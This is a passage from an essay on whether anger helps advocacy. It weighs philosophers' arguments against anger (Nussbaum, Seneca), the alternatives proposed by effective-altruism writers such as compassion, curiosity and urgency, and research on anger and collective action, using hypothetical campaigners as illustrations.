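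Suppose a supermarket chain has publicly promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens by December, and in November it quietly deletes the promise from its website. Ruth, a campaigner, notices but is not angry. She feels compassion for the hens, and she loves justice, in that she wants companies to keep their promises and not profit from breaking them. She asks the chain's buyer what happened and learns that one supplier is a year behind. She proposes a new date, with sales figures published every three months. The chain refuses, so she publicises the broken promise and helps to organise a boycott. She does everything an angry campaigner might have done, and she also knows about the supplier because she asked first.

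Ruth needs both motives. Compassion alone might lead her to let the chain off and spend her time on another company where she could help more hens. That may be the right decision, but if every campaigner made it, companies would learn that they could break promises safely.

Ruth might still lose something by not being angry. With millions of hens to think of, she may feel little compassion on an ordinary day, and then she has to rely on habit and principle. The chain's managers may also mistake her calm for a lack of resolve. Seneca might tell her to feign anger, but that would deceive them.

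A third loss concerns what anger means to victims. Love of All Wisdom's *Nussbaum's revised view of anger* (2019) describes how Nussbaum once raised this point against Seneca, in *The Therapy of Desire*. She told how the writer Elie Wiesel, as a boy in a Nazi death camp, watched the first Allied officer to arrive curse and shout at what he saw, and felt that humanity had come back with that anger. An officer who calmly sent for food and doctors would have helped the boy just as much physically, but would not have shown him that another human being was appalled. Nussbaum could now call the officer's reaction Transition-Anger, if it contained no wish for revenge. Hens would not notice whether Ruth was angry, so this loss matters much less in her campaign than in one for human victims.

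A critic can think anger has little moral value without telling victims to suppress it. Hildebrand and Jackson (2025) argue in *Reframing Affective Injustice* that people can communicate wrongs without anger, but they also defend a right to feel and express it. A campaign could likewise train its staff to stay calm and still give angry victims a platform.

Replacing anger with empathy also has risks. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, meaning feeling what another person feels, is a poor moral guide. He compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel it most for those who are close or similar to them, and empathy for a victim can make them want to hurt whoever they blame. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reasoning, or caring about others without sharing their pain. His warning would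 apply to Ruth if she chose where to campaign because of a photograph of a single hen. Cameron and Spring, who study these emotions, reply that critics of empathy and outrage overlook their important social functions.

### Whether all anger includes a wish for payback

Nussbaum's dilemma applies only to people who want the wrongdoer to suffer. In *On the Ethics of Anger*, the philosopher Bell doubts that all angry people want this, and adds that the wish may be harmless even when they do. Wrongdoers who understand that they did wrong will feel remorse, which is painful, and Bell sees nothing objectionable in wanting them to suffer in this way. According to an essay by Muzumdar, the philosopher David Shoemaker holds that the only goal of anger is to communicate with the wrongdoer, which can help to reconcile the two sides.

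Nussbaum could ask why the angry person wants, say, a landlord to feel remorse. If the reason is that remorse will make him treat his tenants better, the wish is about the future and she can accept it. If the reason is that he deserves the pain, his remorse restores no more than a broken leg would. But Bell's defenders could say that a victim wants the landlord to see the truth about what he did, and that the pain is only a side effect of seeing it. That wish is neither magical thinking nor a concern with rank, so Nussbaum's dilemma doesn't seem to cover it.

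Cates (2019), in *Rethinking Anger as a Desire for Payback*, looks for a middle position in the work of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. She agrees with Nussbaum that it is morally troubling to aim at someone's suffering in return for what they did, but she thinks a person can want an offender justly punished without wanting the suffering itself.

Inside Story's *Anger and Forgiveness*, another review of Nussbaum's book, also challenges her account of the road of status. It contrasts a person snubbed at a party with the black citizens of Ferguson, Missouri, who had good reason to think that the authorities did not respect them as equal citizens. Both could describe their complaint as being about status, but only the party guest's is about rank. Nussbaum can agree, because she regards equal dignity as something everyone has and nobody can win from anyone else. Her view therefore supports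 the Ferguson complaint but counts against pursuing it by humiliating a police officer, which would not give the citizens more dignity.

Anger about future risks fits the dilemma awkwardly, because there is no damage yet to pay back. Seneca's opponent raised a similar puzzle about anger at people who are going to hurt us, and Seneca replied that they already hurt us in intention. That reply works for an enemy with a knife, but a company that takes a reckless risk usually doesn't intend the disaster, so a campaigner's anger has to be about the recklessness. Any penalty the campaigner wants will probably be meant to prevent the disaster, which Nussbaum would approve of.

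Part of the dispute is about what "anger" means. Nussbaum presents King as someone who overcame anger and Pettigrove lists him among the meek, while Cogley uses him as a model of virtuous anger. They agree on most of what King did and admire him for similar reasons. King's speeches contain little anger if anger must include a wish for payback, but a great deal if anger is a response to a wrong that makes a person want to confront or correct it. Under the second definition, Nussbaum's Transition-Anger is simply anger. Seneca, like Nussbaum, used the word narrowly, saying that anger which obeys reason deserves another name.

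Either definition leaves open the factual question of how often people who feel the useful part of anger also want someone to suffer. Haidt's film experiment suggests that the wish is common, but his viewers also wanted the wrongdoer to know why he was suffering, which someone interested only in payback would not need. A campaigner can check her own motives by imagining that the supermarket chain gets rid of cages tomorrow and its chief executive gets a large bonus for it. If that would upset her, she probably wants something more than better lives for hens.

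## The case for balancing compassion, curiosity and urgency

Ruth, the calm campaigner, needed curiosity as well as compassion and a love of justice. Several writers who want to reduce large-scale suffering or catastrophic risk think this work needs a mixture of motives. They disagree about which motives to include, especially guilt. None makes anger the main motive, though some leave room for it.

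### Compassion and consistency

In *Compassionate Purpose* (2026), Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, asks which character traits would most help a person reduce extreme suffering. He uses the old idea of a golden mean between two extremes, but defines the right amount of a trait as the amount that prevents the most suffering. He doesn't think people need to find that exact point, so he advises them to aim for a "golden range" around it.

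Vinding puts the most weight on compassion. Like Bloom, he prefers it to sharing others' pain. He cites a study in which empathy training made people feel worse about others' suffering, and later compassion training reversed the effect. But he wouldn't give up empathy altogether, partly because some studies find that people who feel more empathic distress also give more to charity. He loosely suggests a 70/30 split in favour of compassion.

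He also thinks compassion is not enough. He argues that it is biased towards a few close individuals because it evolved to make parents care for their children. Other people can also exploit it. For example, a compassionate campaigner may call off a protest that was doing good because a meat company's spokesman says it has left his staff in tears. Compassion also won't make a long report on poultry housing more interesting, though curiosity might.

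In *A convergence of moral motivations*, Vinding argues that compassion needs to be combined with consistency. He knows that intense suffering is bad when it happens to him, and concludes that it is just as bad when it happens to anyone else. People can reach this conclusion by reasoning, whatever they feel. In another essay, Vinding imagines choosing whether to save 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive. Someone may feel no more for the thousand than for the ten, but if each chicken's suffering counts equally, they should clearly save the thousand.

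Vinding lists five further motives of his own, among them horror at the worst suffering, fairness and the wish for status. He compares them all to a rope that still holds when one string weakens. He admits that the wish for status fits this comparison badly, because it often leads people away from the work that would help most. His book gives the hypothetical example of John, who isn't motivated to work on a promising project because someone else would get the credit. John then builds a case for a more visible project until he believes it.

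The list doesn't include anger, and fairness, as Vinding describes it, concerns his luck in being born human and in a fairly rich country, for which nobody is to blame. But he writes in his book that anger can help people resist unfairness, and he recommends a compassion that is "assertive and fiery". The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, likewise gives the example of an undercover journalist whose compassion comes with anger at a company's wrongdoing. A campaigner who followed Vinding could therefore be angry, but she would have other reasons to keep working when she wasn't.

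### Guilt and what could replace it

Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, often worry that they aren't doing enough. In 2015 Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began a series of essays about this worry called *Replacing guilt*. He describes people who binge-watch television and turn their guilt into a burst of work the next day, and others who feel guilty whenever they stop before they collapse. He thinks guilt is an unhealthy and inefficient motive.

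In *Don't steer with guilt*, Soares calls guilt a strange tool because it "works by not occurring". A person attaches guilt to the futures she wants to avoid, and if the tool works, she avoids them and never feels guilty. By that standard, guilt isn't working for someone who feels it every weekend.

*Replacing Guilt* aims to replace guilt entirely with intrinsic motivation. Soares asks readers to drop their obligations and consider where they would put their effort if there were nothing they "should" do. He treats failure as information about what to do next. His later essays have titles such as "Desperation", "Recklessness" and "Defiance", so he isn't recommending calm.

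Removing a motive is risky if nothing replaces it. While Soares was publishing the series, three people told him that he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer use guilt as motivation. Soares replied that he had partly intended this. Other readers were enthusiastic, including Akash, who had studied psychology for several years and thought that at least a fifth of the people they knew should read the whole series. These reactions show that the essays can affect people strongly, but not whether people who give up guilt do more good over a career.

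Vinding thinks that critics of guilt sometimes go too far. He cites studies suggesting that proneness to guilt helps people treat others well, and he would keep a moderate amount of it. His disagreement with Soares may be smaller than it looks. Maria's guilt about her neighbour concerned one omission, and she could make up for it. Vinding's example is Nadia, who lies on the couch on a Saturday, reads about tragedies and feels like a fraud for not working. Nothing she does can end this guilt, because there will always be more tragedies. A campaigner could act on guilt about something she can repair and still ignore guilt about resting.

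### Curiosity and the defence of a side

Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote *The Scout Mindset* (2021) about the wish to see things as they are rather than as one would like them to be. In an interview with Matthews (2021), *The book that changed how I think about thinking*, she includes curiosity about what is true in her definition of scout mindset. She contrasts this with soldier mindset, in which people defend their beliefs against any threatening evidence. She told the MBS.works podcast (2021) that people often do this unconsciously, and that even those who know they are biased find it hard to catch themselves rationalising.

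*Reflections on The Scout Mindset* points out that people with mistaken beliefs about the world may not get the effects they expect from their actions. For example, a campaigner who wrongly thinks that shoppers decide which eggs a supermarket stocks may spend years handing out leaflets when the supermarket's buyer makes that decision.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Galef learned that just telling people to avoid bias doesn't work, so her book focuses on emotions and identity. She once resolved to avoid labels such as "vegan". Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* connects this decision with the conflicts such labels bring between groups. She later decided to accept some labels but hold them lightly, which *When beliefs become identities, truth-seeking becomes hard* explains as treating a label as a set of beliefs, any of which a person can drop. Galef also suggests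 adopting the identity of a scout.

A reader's *Book Review* lists her signs that a belief has become part of someone's identity. They include righteous or defiant language, insults, and pleasure in the other side's misfortune. Outraged campaigners often show some of these signs. But Srinivasan could reply that a person who calls a cruel practice cruel may be right. The signs are a good reason to recheck a belief, but they don't show that it is false.

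Curiosity can also lead someone to discover an injustice and fight it, though continuing the fight takes courage too. In her talk *Why scout mindset is crucial to good judgment*, Galef gives the example of the Dreyfus affair. In 1894 a French military court convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of treason. Another officer, Georges Picquart, was curious enough to discover that the army had the wrong man. He kept fighting to clear Dreyfus, and the army imprisoned Picquart for a time.

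Campaigns may depend on the soldier's loyalty more than Galef's argument allows. Kling's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* quotes her as saying that human instincts suit an older world, and that people's happiness now depends less on fitting into the groups they were born into. But a campaign still needs people who will stay with the group through a bad year.

### The argument over emotion in effective altruism

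Michel, a member of the effective altruism movement, argued on its online forum that the movement's members say too little about the emotions behind their work. He doesn't favour any single emotion, and is open to awe at what the future could hold, outrage at cruelty and fear of catastrophe if they inspire people to do good. As a psychology student he had argued against relying on emotions, and he still thinks they are unreliable guides to whom to help. He advises people to draw motivation from their emotions and use careful reasoning to decide where to direct their efforts.

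Michel gives the example of someone explaining biosecurity, the effort to prevent pandemics and biological attacks. He says they should describe the millions of people who could die as well as the ways to intervene. He would also like members to discuss their motives at work, write more fiction, and take late-night walks together at small retreats.

Most commenters liked the essay. One objected that it discussed only benefits, although moral outrage can also do severe harm. Another worried that people would drift from distressing causes towards ones that feel good, such as work inspired by awe at the future. Michel replied that people should first choose a cause by reasoning, then look for something in it that moves them.

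This order is sensible, but it works best if people have to choose only once. Strong feelings about one group of victims motivate people, but they also affect which evidence people notice. Someone who chose to focus on helping pigs five years ago and has watched videos of pigs ever since may find it hard to consider that fish might need help more.

In another forum essay, Aaron worries about losing the sense of urgency. At 16 he went backpacking in Alaska with a Scout troop that had brought too little food. For a week he ate about 1,300 calories a day, probably less than half of what he burned, and came close to grasping how urgent hunger is. Five years later he could describe the feeling but couldn't bring it back, and he noticed he had started telling the story as a joke.

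Aaron thinks that comfortable people cannot fully recall intense pain and people in intense pain cannot think about anyone else, so hardly anyone feels its urgency when they could help others. He wants readers to face the worst suffering anyway, but not to live burdened by it, because he sees no justice in suffering on behalf of others. One commenter said that their wish to prevent intense suffering had faded, partly because they now worked to preserve what is good about humanity.

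### Where the motives conflict

Compassion for a vivid case can make people less willing to ask which suffering matters most. Suppose Tom has £10,000 to give away and has just seen footage of a pig screaming in a gas chamber. One charity could use his money to spare 1,000 pigs that death. Another could get slaughterhouses to stun 100,000 farmed fish before killing them. The pig charity is the better choice only if sparing one pig matters more than 100 times as much as stunning one fish.

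That may be true, depending on how likely fish are to feel pain, how intense the pain is and how long it lasts. Tom won't find out by watching the footage again, and it may make him resent the question. But if he spends a year reading about fish nerves, he may lose the feeling that made him want to give. He could set a date for the decision, put the footage aside until then, and go back to such footage later if his motivation fades. Aaron's essay leaves him with a similar problem. He is sure that extreme suffering is urgent, but he doesn't know whether to start with farm animals, wild animals or people who lack pain relief.

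Urgency can also conflict with finding out what works. Imagine a group with enough money for 60 months and two possible campaigns. One would do 10 units of good a month and the other only 1, but the group doesn't know which is which. It can guess now or study the question first.

| Plan | Months left for the campaign | Chance of choosing the better one | Expected units of good |
|---|---|---|---|
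| Start now | 60 | 50% | 330 |
| Study for 6 months | 54 | 80% | 443 |
| Study for 12 months | 48 | 85% | 415 |

With these invented numbers, the first six months of study are well worth the delay, but the next six aren't. A real deadline can change the answer. If parliament votes on cages in three months, a group that studies for six will miss the vote. A strong feeling of urgency doesn't show that a deadline exists, so the group has to check.

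The choice is harder when nobody knows the deadline, as with many catastrophic risks. Vinding advises people who are very uncertain to avoid irreversible decisions and build skills that would be useful in many situations. He also warns against waiting too long, giving the example of Lea, who reads extensively about suffering but does very little to help because she wants to get her life in order first.

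Urgency can conflict with endurance, as in Vinding's example of Ben, who works so hard that he sleeps five hours a night, rarely sees friends and keeps making serious mistakes. As a permanent routine, this undermines the work he is trying to speed up. A few short nights might be worth it if a vote were ten days away, because he could recover afterwards. Vinding recommends seeing the work as a gradual process, with time to rest and learn.

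Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years might object that they don't need to last for thirty. That would be a good reason to skip a ten-year plan for learning new skills, but not to live like Ben, since tiredness can impair judgement within weeks. A group's exhausted members can also put others off joining. Vinding says on the web page for *Compassionate Purpose* that people judge a group partly by how well its members seem to be doing.

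Each writer would give up something different to manage these conflicts. Vinding would give up the wish to do everything at once, some emotional empathy, and projects that appeal mainly for their status. Soares would give up guilt altogether, even if some people work less for a while. Galef would give up the comfort of always defending her own side, and Aaron the comfort of looking away. Michel would give up some privacy and composure but still choose a cause carefully.

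### Whether balance is an excuse

Balance may also be a comfortable answer for people who dislike confrontation. A policy officer at an animal charity, for example, might have lunch with ministry officials twice a year. She can describe listening to their reasons as curiosity, sympathising with their difficult position as compassion, and accepting a lack of change as patience. She also has a reason not to criticise them publicly, since they might stop inviting her. The reader's *Book Review* mentions that critics might associate scout mindset with "enlightened centrists" and with treating both sides as equally right.

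This objection draws heavily on Vinding, who thinks the wish for status pushes people towards widely approved positions without their noticing, and that people who want to be cooperative may fail to criticise bad ideas. The policy officer may be reasoning just as John did when he talked himself into the more visible project.

But a balanced campaigner can still confront people, as Ruth did with her boycott. The policy officer could write down in January what the ministry must do by June and what the charity will say publicly if it doesn't. If the ministry misses the deadline and she finds a reason for another lunch instead of going public, the objection probably applies to her.

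Another reply is that a movement can be balanced even if its members are not. One organisation could express outrage in public, another could negotiate, and a third could study which harms are worst. This would be a natural extension of Vinding's view, although he doesn't propose emotional roles for organisations himself. He says that the most useful traits vary between people and situations, and that the best level of agreeableness depends on whether we are dealing with fair-minded people or with people who want to exploit us. He also criticises the "single-player" view, in which everyone wants to be the hero, and points out that people may do more good by assisting others.

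The Dreyfus affair shows how such roles can fit together. Picquart's investigation alone had not freed Dreyfus. In 1898 the novelist Émile Zola published a furious open letter that accused senior officers by name, and his case would have been much weaker without Picquart's work.

A division of roles can still go wrong. People may choose the role they find most comfortable, leaving a movement with many negotiators and no protesters, or the reverse. Outsiders may not distinguish between the organisations, and whether angry groups help or harm the moderates beside them is a separate factual question. The groups also have to listen to one another. If the negotiators confirm in March that the supermarket's last supplier has removed its cages, but protesters are still outside the shops in April, the chain has less reason to keep its next promise.

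## Does anger move people to act?

People who feel angry about an injustice are more likely than others to say they will protest against it, and somewhat more likely to actually protest. Hundreds of studies show this pattern, so Cherry is probably right that anger makes people more willing to act. But the link is moderate, and for some people, such as employees who want to change their own company, it seems to be reversed.

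### Identity, injustice and efficacy

Social scientists once expected the most deprived people to protest the most. Stouffer and colleagues found in 1949 that deprivation didn't reliably predict even who felt dissatisfied. Military police were promoted slowly but were more satisfied than men in the air corps, who were promoted quickly, because the police didn't compare themselves with the airmen. Later researchers therefore asked whether people saw their own treatment as unfair. Critics objected that almost every society contains unfairness, so unfairness can't explain why people protest at some times and not others. They thought people protest when they have the means to win. Other researchers emphasised how strongly people identify with a group.

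Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), combined these explanations in what they call the social identity model. Suppose Maria's landlord announces that he will double the service charge for the whole building. According to the model, she might come to join a protest as follows:

1. Maria thinks of herself as one of the tenants, and not only as a person who rents a flat. This alone makes her more likely to join, because she feels she owes it to the others.
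2. Because she identifies with the tenants, she sees the charge as a wrong done to "us". She is angry about it even though she could afford to pay.
3. Identifying with them also makes her more confident that the tenants can win if they act together.
4. Her anger and her confidence each make her more likely to act.

They tested the model by pooling 182 results from studies of people who protested, or said they would, on behalf of their own group.

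| Motive | Average correlation with collective action |
|---|---|
| Sense of injustice, however measured | .35 |
| Injustice that people felt, for example as anger or resentment | .49 |
| Injustice that people perceived, whatever they felt | .34 |
| Belief that the group can succeed | .34 |
| Identification with the disadvantaged group | .34 |
| Identification with a movement | .43 |

Psychologists usually call a correlation of about .30 medium and one of .50 large. Suppose 200 people are split into two equal groups, one with a stronger sense of injustice than the other. If injustice were unrelated to protest, about 50 people from each group would be among the 100 most active. With a correlation of .35, about 61 of those 100 would come from the more aggrieved group and 39 from the other. With the .49 correlation for felt injustice, the numbers would be about 66 and 34. Knowing that someone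 is angry therefore improves a guess about whether they will act, but the guess will still often be wrong.

The gap between .49 and .34 suggests that people are more likely to act when they feel an injustice than when they only recognise it. Two tenants may agree that a new charge is unfair, but the angry one is more likely to come to a meeting about it. However, the felt-injustice category also included dissatisfaction, so .49 isn't a measure of anger alone.

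People with a strong sense of injustice were only slightly more likely than others to think that their group could succeed (a correlation of .12). This is consistent with the weakness of the evidence that anger depends on believing something can be done. It also means a campaign can make people angry without making them any more confident of success, and in this model that confidence contributes about as much to action as a sense of injustice does.

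Injustice had a correlation of .41 with action against sudden grievances, such as a rise in tuition fees, but only .28 with action against long-standing ones, such as discrimination against women. Van Zomeren and colleagues suggest that people come to accept lasting disadvantages, and that anger is mainly a response to something new. Factory farming and carbon emissions are long-standing problems, so a campaigner may find it easier to rouse people over a single event, such as a supermarket deleting its promise about caged eggs, than over the cages themselves.

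In *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people. They again found medium-sized effects for injustice, efficacy and identity, and they added a fourth motive, moral conviction, the firm belief that something is right or wrong in itself. Moral conviction, felt injustice and identification with a movement were the strongest specific motives. This gives some support to critics of anger, because a person can have a strong moral conviction without being angry, like Ruth, the calm campaigner who organised a boycott.

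### When people doubt that anything will work

In the social identity model, anger and efficacy are separate motives whose effects add up. The communication researcher Monique Mitchell Turner thinks the effect of anger depends on efficacy, which she divides into response efficacy, the belief that an effective solution exists, and self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can help bring it about. In her Anger Activism Model, people with high efficacy do more the angrier they are. For people with low efficacy, moderate anger helps, but extreme anger overwhelms them, and they give up or become aggressive.

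Experiments on the model have had mixed results, partly because researchers struggled to make people extremely angry or convince them that nothing would work. An election campaign can do both. In *From outrage to action*, Turner, Reinhart and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,049 American adults in the five weeks before the November 2024 presidential election. People rated their anger from 0 to 100 and named its main cause, such as Donald Trump, Kamala Harris or the media. They then wrote what could be done about it and rated their confidence that they could help. The researchers called this confidence response efficacy, although it also covers self-efficacy, and scored it as zero for anyone who wrote that nothing could be done. Finally, people said whether they intended to vote and how willing they were to do eight other things, such as canvassing for their candidate.

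Among people with low response efficacy, those who were very angry were less likely to say they would vote, as Turner's model predicted. But they were more willing to canvass and volunteer, though the model predicted that they would withdraw. Among people with high response efficacy, anger made no clear difference to either, though the model predicted that it would increase both.

The researchers suggest that confident people were already so committed that anger could add little. Very angry people with little confidence may have thought that one vote wouldn't matter but that helping their candidate's campaign still had some value.

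The evidence for the fall in voting is thin. Only about 4% of the sample, or roughly 46 people, said they wouldn't vote, and the result barely reached statistical significance. Turner and colleagues say in their discussion that the fall was clearest among people who doubted their own political competence, but the results for that group were not significant. They estimated 44 effects of anger in the paper, and six were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. They also counted any score of 4 or more as high efficacy, although response efficacy ran from 0 to 100. If they applied this cut-off literally, their "high" group included people with almost no confidence.

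They conclude that "anger needs a ladder", meaning that campaigners who arouse anger should also offer people concrete steps they believe they can take. This is sensible advice, but the survey doesn't show that confidence helps turn anger into action. Confident people were keen to take part, and anger made no clear difference to how keen they were. If anything, this suggests that a campaign whose supporters are already angry should use its next leaflet to show them what could work.

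### Anger among the climate emotions

Climate change is useful for comparing emotions because people can feel several about it at once. *The strength and content of climate anger* (Gregersen, Andersen and Tvinnereim, 2023) analysed a survey of 2,046 people in Norway, where a large oil and gas industry shapes climate policy. It examined how the strength of people's emotions related to their activism, their support for climate policies and their individual efforts to reduce emissions. ZME Science's *Channeling anger could help us fight climate change* reports how each emotion related to these outcomes after the researchers controlled for the others.

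| Emotion | Activism | Support for climate policy | Individual efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Yes, the strongest link | Yes | No |
| Fear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sadness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guilt | No | Yes | No |
| Hope | No | Yes | Yes |

The results for anger make sense if anger involves blaming someone else. A person who thinks others are at fault has a reason to pressure them, but no new reason to fly less. The results for guilt are more surprising. Maria's guilt made her want to make up for her own omission, but Norwegians who felt guilty about the climate did no more than others to cut their own emissions.

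The survey also asked people what made them angry about climate change. According to Faunalytics' *Does Climate Anger Lead To Climate Activism?*, more than half of the angry respondents mentioned human actions or qualities, such as causing the problem, failing to act or not caring. Another 31% mentioned politicians and others with the power to do more. About 10% gave what the researchers call contrarian reasons, such as doubting the threat or disliking climate policies.

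People who were angry about human actions or qualities did more on all three measures, but those who blamed politicians or other responsible agents did not. This is some evidence against the view, held by some campaigners, that anger works best when it has a named culprit. Perhaps people who blame politicians also tend to think that politicians should solve the problem. The contrarians did less on every measure, so a campaign that simply made more people angry about the climate could increase opposition as well as support.

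The survey doesn't show how much anger could help a campaign when people don't feel strongly about its subject. The Norwegian Citizen Panel's *How do Norwegians feel about climate change?* reports that sadness was the most common emotion and that people's feelings were generally weak. Faunalytics also points out that being active may have made people angrier.

### Angry employees

Campaigns often need help from people inside the organisations they want to change. Kellogg Insight's *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism* (2020) describes research by Katherine DeCelles, Scott Sonenshein and Brayden King on whether anger also moves these people to act.

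DeCelles and her colleagues began in 2011 with Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against the financial industry. Finance workers who sympathised with the movement were reluctant to admit it in front of colleagues at lunch, but were more open in bars after work. The researchers surveyed 103 of these sympathisers and 160 activists camping in Zuccotti Park. The angrier the finance workers were, the less likely they were to say they would do something for the movement. Among the activists, the angrier ones were slightly more willing to act, but this result was not statistically significant.

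A second survey covered members of Net Impact, an organisation for people who want to change business from within. Angrier members were more afraid that acting would damage their reputation at work, and more fearful members were less likely to act. The direct link between anger and inaction was weak and not statistically significant this time.

The third study was an experiment with full-time workers. The researchers asked half of them (the insiders) to choose a social issue they cared about at their own workplace, and the other half (the outsiders) to choose one that concerned businesses in general. Some then described what made them most angry about the issue, and the rest described it dispassionately. After writing a letter to a manager, they rated how likely they were to act, on a scale up to 5. The angry group's average was higher than the dispassionate group's among outsiders (4.35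 versus 3.85) but lower among insiders (3.88 versus 4.15). Anger made both insiders and outsiders more afraid for their careers, but only insiders became less willing to act as a result.

Suppose a supermarket's egg buyer privately dislikes cages. An angry leaflet might bring more protesters to the shop but make her less likely to raise the subject at work. King suggests that pride in the company or loyalty to it might do more to make her speak up, but the researchers had not tested this.

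Fear of punishment doesn't always have this effect. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) combines surveys of 852 protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey. It reports that protesters who saw a greater risk of repression were more outraged and felt a stronger duty to act, and that both were associated with a greater willingness to protest. But these people had already chosen to protest, and they were angry about the repression itself. The egg buyer hasn't made that choice, and she probably wants to keep her job and her colleagues' good opinion.

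Efficacy can also mean strengthening the movement. The surveyed protesters were more willing to act if they thought that protest would do this, and they were not mainly counting on political success. A campaigner who doesn't expect to win for twenty years could likewise feel that a small protest was worthwhile because thirty new people came.

### Hope and being moved

When Ali and colleagues asked people which emotions they associated with activism, hope came a close second to anger. But the Norwegian survey found no link between hope and activism. One plausible reason, from an argument van Zomeren and colleagues describe, is that people with too much faith in success may expect change to come whether or not they take part. Two tenants might both say in a survey that they feel hopeful, but one who hopes the landlord will see sense can wait, while one who believes he will give way only if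 everyone signs the complaint has a reason to sign it.

Other researchers think a different positive emotion, being moved, connects efficacy with action. This is the warm and sometimes tearful feeling people may get when they see strangers come together for a common purpose. On this view, people can be led to join in by anger that a group is being wronged or by being moved by what the group can do together.

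*Testing the anger and the being-moved path to anti-wind farm protest* reports two experiments designed to test these routes separately. The researchers gave 473 people texts and another 168 people videos about either fairness or what people can achieve together. They then measured people's emotions and their intentions to act over the building of wind farms. People who oppose climate measures, such as wind farm protesters, can also feel both emotions.

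The feeling of being moved could suit long campaigns because it doesn't require a culprit or a fresh outrage. A yearly gathering of volunteers might produce it, but mostly in people who have already joined, whereas a video of wrongdoing can reach those who have never heard of the campaign.

### From intentions to years of work

Most of this research measures what people say they would do. In the 2008 analysis, a sense of injustice had a correlation of .45 with favourable attitudes to collective action, .36 with intentions to take part, and only .21 with behaviour. In the earlier example, a correlation of .21 would mean that about 57 of the 100 more aggrieved people were among the most active, compared with 43 of the others. The larger 2021 analysis found a similar drop, from .39 for measures such as intentions to .25 for behaviour.

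Some drop is expected, because a person who sincerely plans to attend a demonstration may have to work that day. Intentions are still informative, though. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite research in which Dutch farmers' stated intentions predicted well whether they joined demonstrations and blockades over the following two years. A bigger problem is that many studies count people's reports of past protests as behaviour. A person's anger today can't have caused them to march last spring, although the march may have made them angrier.

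It is therefore hard to tell how much of the link exists because anger causes action. Political friends, for instance, might make someone both angrier and more likely to protest. The 2008 analysis compared studies that could support causal conclusions, such as those that changed how unjust a situation seemed, with studies that could not. The average correlations for injustice were almost identical (.37 and .36), which the researchers took as strong support for a causal effect. But similar averages don't show that the surveys measured the same thing as the experiments. In the 2021 analysis, only 9 of 259 results on injustice allowed causal conclusions, and their average correlation was .29. Gregersen likewise writes in a University of Bergen publication that much of the research on climate emotions is correlational and that researchers need to look for causes.

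Anger is also hard to isolate in an experiment. A researcher who tells students that a fee rise is unfair changes their beliefs as well as their feelings. The experiment on employees came closer to isolating it, because everyone had chosen an issue they already cared about and only some were asked to dwell on their anger. But it measured intentions shortly after a writing exercise, when the anger was fresh.

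Even the longer studies cover only a small part of a campaigner's working life. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (2026) measured the intentions of 1,427 self-described supporters of climate action three times over a year. Only a quarter scored above the midpoint of the scale for conventional action, so many supporters had no strong intention of taking even that kind of action.

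In *A unique motivational profile for activists?*, Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues (2025) surveyed activists in the United States and Israel, who had been politically active for about eight to eleven years on average, and American sympathisers, few of whom had recently demonstrated. The table shows how closely people's willingness to act was linked to their anger and to their ties to activists, meaning how many of their friends were activists and how often those friends invited them to take part. Each figure allows for the other motives and can be read much like a correlation, with 0 meaning no link.

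| Sample | Anger | Ties to other activists |
|---|---|---|
| 407 US racial justice activists, 2015 | .16 | .23 |
| 398 US sympathisers, 2015 | .10, not significant | .07, not significant |
| 99 Israeli activists against the occupation | .21 | .25 |
| 439 activists from the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests | .00, not significant | .31 |

Ties to other activists predicted willingness to act in all three activist samples, while anger did so in only two. An activist may be angry before she has any friends in the movement, and may later keep going to marches because friends ask her.

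The table probably understates the importance of anger. The 2020 activists rated their anger at 6 out of 7 on average, so it could hardly explain why some were keener to take part than others. Anger might also lead people to identify with a movement, in which case the estimate for identification would include some of anger's effect. Still, a campaign that keeps its members angry but never invites them to anything is probably neglecting identification, the more useful motive. Pliskin and colleagues asked only about willingness to take part in future, so their results can't show whether angry activists are more or less likely to drop out.

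### Anger on behalf of others

The 2008 analysis covered only people acting for their own disadvantaged group. Agostini and van Zomeren found that all four motives, including injustice, also predicted action by members of advantaged groups in solidarity with disadvantaged ones, as when white people protest against racism.

The chance of success may matter less to allies than to victims. *Applying the Dynamic Dual Pathway Model of Approach Coping to Collective Action* reports a survey of people at a 2019 pride parade in Cologne. Anger predicted willingness to take further action among both heterosexual allies and LGBTIQ+ people, but the belief that the group could succeed predicted it only among LGBTIQ+ people. This may be because allies lose less if the protest fails, though the survey didn't test the reason.

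People can also act against wrongs by their own side. *'This will bring shame on our nation'* examines the emotions that 186 people expected to feel about wrongdoing by their own country. Those who thought the conduct less legitimate expected to be angrier, and the angrier people expected to be, the more willing they were to protest and to support reparation. The evidence that guilt led to protest was less clear. If expected anger can motivate people, campaigners against future catastrophes may be able to use it before a disaster happens, by asking people how they would feel if their government had ignored a warning. But people can more easily imagine being angry at a government's decision than at a risk that many companies and countries create together.

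None of these studies concerned victims who cannot speak for themselves. A heterosexual marcher in Cologne could talk to the people she was supporting and think of them as part of the same movement. An animal advocate can't identify with hens in this way, and nobody can meet the people of the 23rd century. The social identity model could still apply to these advocates because they may identify with their fellow advocates, and identification with a movement predicted action better than identification with a disadvantaged group did.

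The result from Cologne is therefore a warning for advocates. If anger makes them willing to act whether or not they expect to succeed, they could keep going to protests that achieve nothing. Because hens can't tell advocates whether a campaign is helping, someone in the campaign has to check whether the supermarket is buying fewer eggs from caged birds.

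## Does anger keep advocates going or wear them out?

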